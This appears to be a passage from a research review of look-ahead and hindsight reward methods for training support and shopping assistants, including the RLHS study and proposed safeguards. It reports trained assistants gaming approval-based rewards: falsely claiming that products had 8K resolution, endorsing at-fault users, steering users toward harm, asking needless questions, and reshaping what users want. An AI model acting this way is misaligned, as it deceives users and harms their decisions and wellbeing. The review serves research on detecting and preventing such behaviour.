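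Looking ahead can also correct misleading first impressions, if the simulated future includes the consequences of following the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", tested this with shopping assistants:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
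2. After the chat, the customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A model simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
5. PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these preferences.

The comparison method leaves out the third step, so the customer judges the chat without knowing how the purchase turned out.

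RLHS counts as a look-ahead reward because a reply's score depends on what happens after it. The simulated future includes a decision and its result as well as more conversation. The assistant can influence which television the customer buys, but it can't change its resolution by describing it differently. Liang and colleagues note that the simulated outcome can stay independent of the assistant's claims if the outcome model isn't given the chat.

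RLFF-ESC has no such separation, because the simulated person and the judge both read what the assistant wrote. If false reassurance makes the simulated person feel better, RLFF-ESC rewards that relief.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the purchase served the customer:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product doesn't meet the requirement}\\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

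Here $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest suitable product. Someone who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 gets a utility of 0.8.

These are the simulated results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, rated before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
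| PPO, rated before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rated after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but usually bought the wrong product. In one example, that assistant falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

The outcome model didn't have to be very good. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate outcomes, but utility with PPO was still 0.12 when the much smaller assistant model simulated them instead.

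Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people on Prolific for the human study and used two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked about the products and got answers the assistant had written in advance. They rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

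| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants would have seemed about equally good from the ratings given before the outcome. This is strong evidence for delaying the rating when a consequence is easy to check. But participants weren't spending their own money on products they needed, and a missing feature is much easier to check than the effect of advice on someone's life.

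### What this means for emotional support

Suppose someone missed a close friend's wedding and asks whether they should apologise. Replying "You did nothing wrong, and a real friend would understand" may make them feel better immediately. Asking how the friend reacted may make them feel worse at first, but it could lead to an apology that saves the friendship.

A judge that scores replies by whether the person feels better after a few turns may favour the reassurance. A longer simulated chat wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the friend isn't in it. The simulation would have to include what the person did next and how the friend responded, and a language model would have to guess both.

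The same kind of judge may reward agreement, or a warm goodbye before the person has raised the hardest part of their problem. The speed bonus used by Yang and colleagues adds to the pressure to finish early. But researchers have observed only some of these effects in models trained with look-ahead rewards:

| Effect | Status in look-ahead training | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing someone who is at fault | Observed with RLVER's reward | People often prefer sycophantic assistants |
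| Steering users towards harmful acts | Observed in a two-turn setting designed to reward it | Encouragement of harm also arose with immediate rewards |
| Asking needless questions | Observed when CollabLLM answered clear questions about short passages | – |
| Offering empty reassurance | Expected | People felt better after talking to a sycophantic assistant |
| Ending the conversation too early | Expected | Meta's assistant added needless goodbyes under an immediate reward |
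| Making people less satisfied with their social lives | Expected | Observed in people using a sycophantic assistant |

### Immediate rewards have the same fault

A defender of look-ahead rewards can reply that immediate rewards also favour pleasant but harmful answers, and ignore consequences altogether. The evidence supports this, since Meta's hearts, the therapy-like conversations and the immediate ratings in *RLHS* all led to bad behaviour without any look-ahead. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve people's well-being, warns that short-term ratings train models to confuse empathy with endorsement. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later.

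But while an immediate reward encourages a model to please the user now, a look-ahead reward can also encourage it to change what the user does or wants, so that they become easier to please later. This happened in the advice setting. Some researchers expect the problem to grow with longer horizons. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to 10 steps, but it was too unstable to test this properly.

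Adding turns therefore isn't enough if the reward still measures only how pleased the user is. *RLHS* has an advantage because it scores a consequence that the assistant can't change by making it sound better.

### Safeguards and their evidence

One safeguard is to test with a different simulator or judge from the one used in training, as Suh and colleagues did. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) reports a gain that shrank when the simulator changed. A support method called PRINCIPLES succeeded 8.7 percentage points more often than ordinary prompting when DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user, but only 4.2 points more often when Claude Opus 4.6 did.

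Replacing the judge doesn't fix the problem if the new judge rewards the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues replaced RLVER's emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater had no access to the user's hidden goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Training with 50% validation-seekers instead of none still raised endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The increase was 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the original reward. The conversations still showed how pleased the simulated users were, which probably influenced the rater's scores.

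The choice of test matters too. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CARE, a method that writes new scoring criteria for each turn of a support conversation. Adding it to RLVER and MICA improved results on three benchmarks under three independent judges. One benchmark was EQ-Bench 3, where Zhang and colleagues' models showed no pattern linked to the share of validation-seekers. A better score on EQ-Bench 3, even from several judges, therefore doesn't rule out lower standards for endorsement. The CARE paper recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

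Checking outcomes after the conversation addresses the problem more directly, but it is expensive. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 390 people per assistant at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers also have to choose the right outcome to reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people with the sycophantic assistant became more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family, and less satisfied with their social lives. Researchers who reward return visits could count such a change as a success. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that anyone training for long-term benefit should state whose welfare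 counts, over what period and according to which values.

Another option is to penalize the unwanted behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties of their own and got inconsistent results. One version removed all of the excess endorsement in one training run, part of it in another and none of it in a third.

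Penalties for needless questions have a similar problem. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests task-completing agents with emotional users, found that empathetic replies came with more follow-up questions, which it suggests can lengthen a conversation without advancing the task. The reward in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* gives no immediate credit to a question that brings out no new information. This suits restaurant booking, but in emotional support a question may help someone feel heard even if their answer adds no facts.

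Researchers can also change the simulated users. Zhu and colleagues tell theirs not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. A generic acknowledgement should change anger or trust by only one or two points, and large improvements normally require several good replies in a row. This makes empty reassurance less rewarding, though a convincing false promise could still be rewarded.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest limiting the share of validation-seekers, since Qwen's endorsement rate didn't rise without them. Removing validation-seekers would improve the reward but make the simulated population less realistic, because real people seek validation. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding users who reward being challenged, to balance the validation-seekers' influence.

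Human review works best for faults that are visible in a single reply. Han and colleagues compared replies from their three versions by hand and saw that the tone had become more positive and bubbly. To catch the fault in the booking conversations, a reviewer would also need to know that the tool had failed. Lower standards for endorsement are even harder to spot, because a single supportive reply may look reasonable. Reviewers would need many cases where they already know whether the user was at fault, and would have to compare how often the assistant endorses users in each group before and after training.
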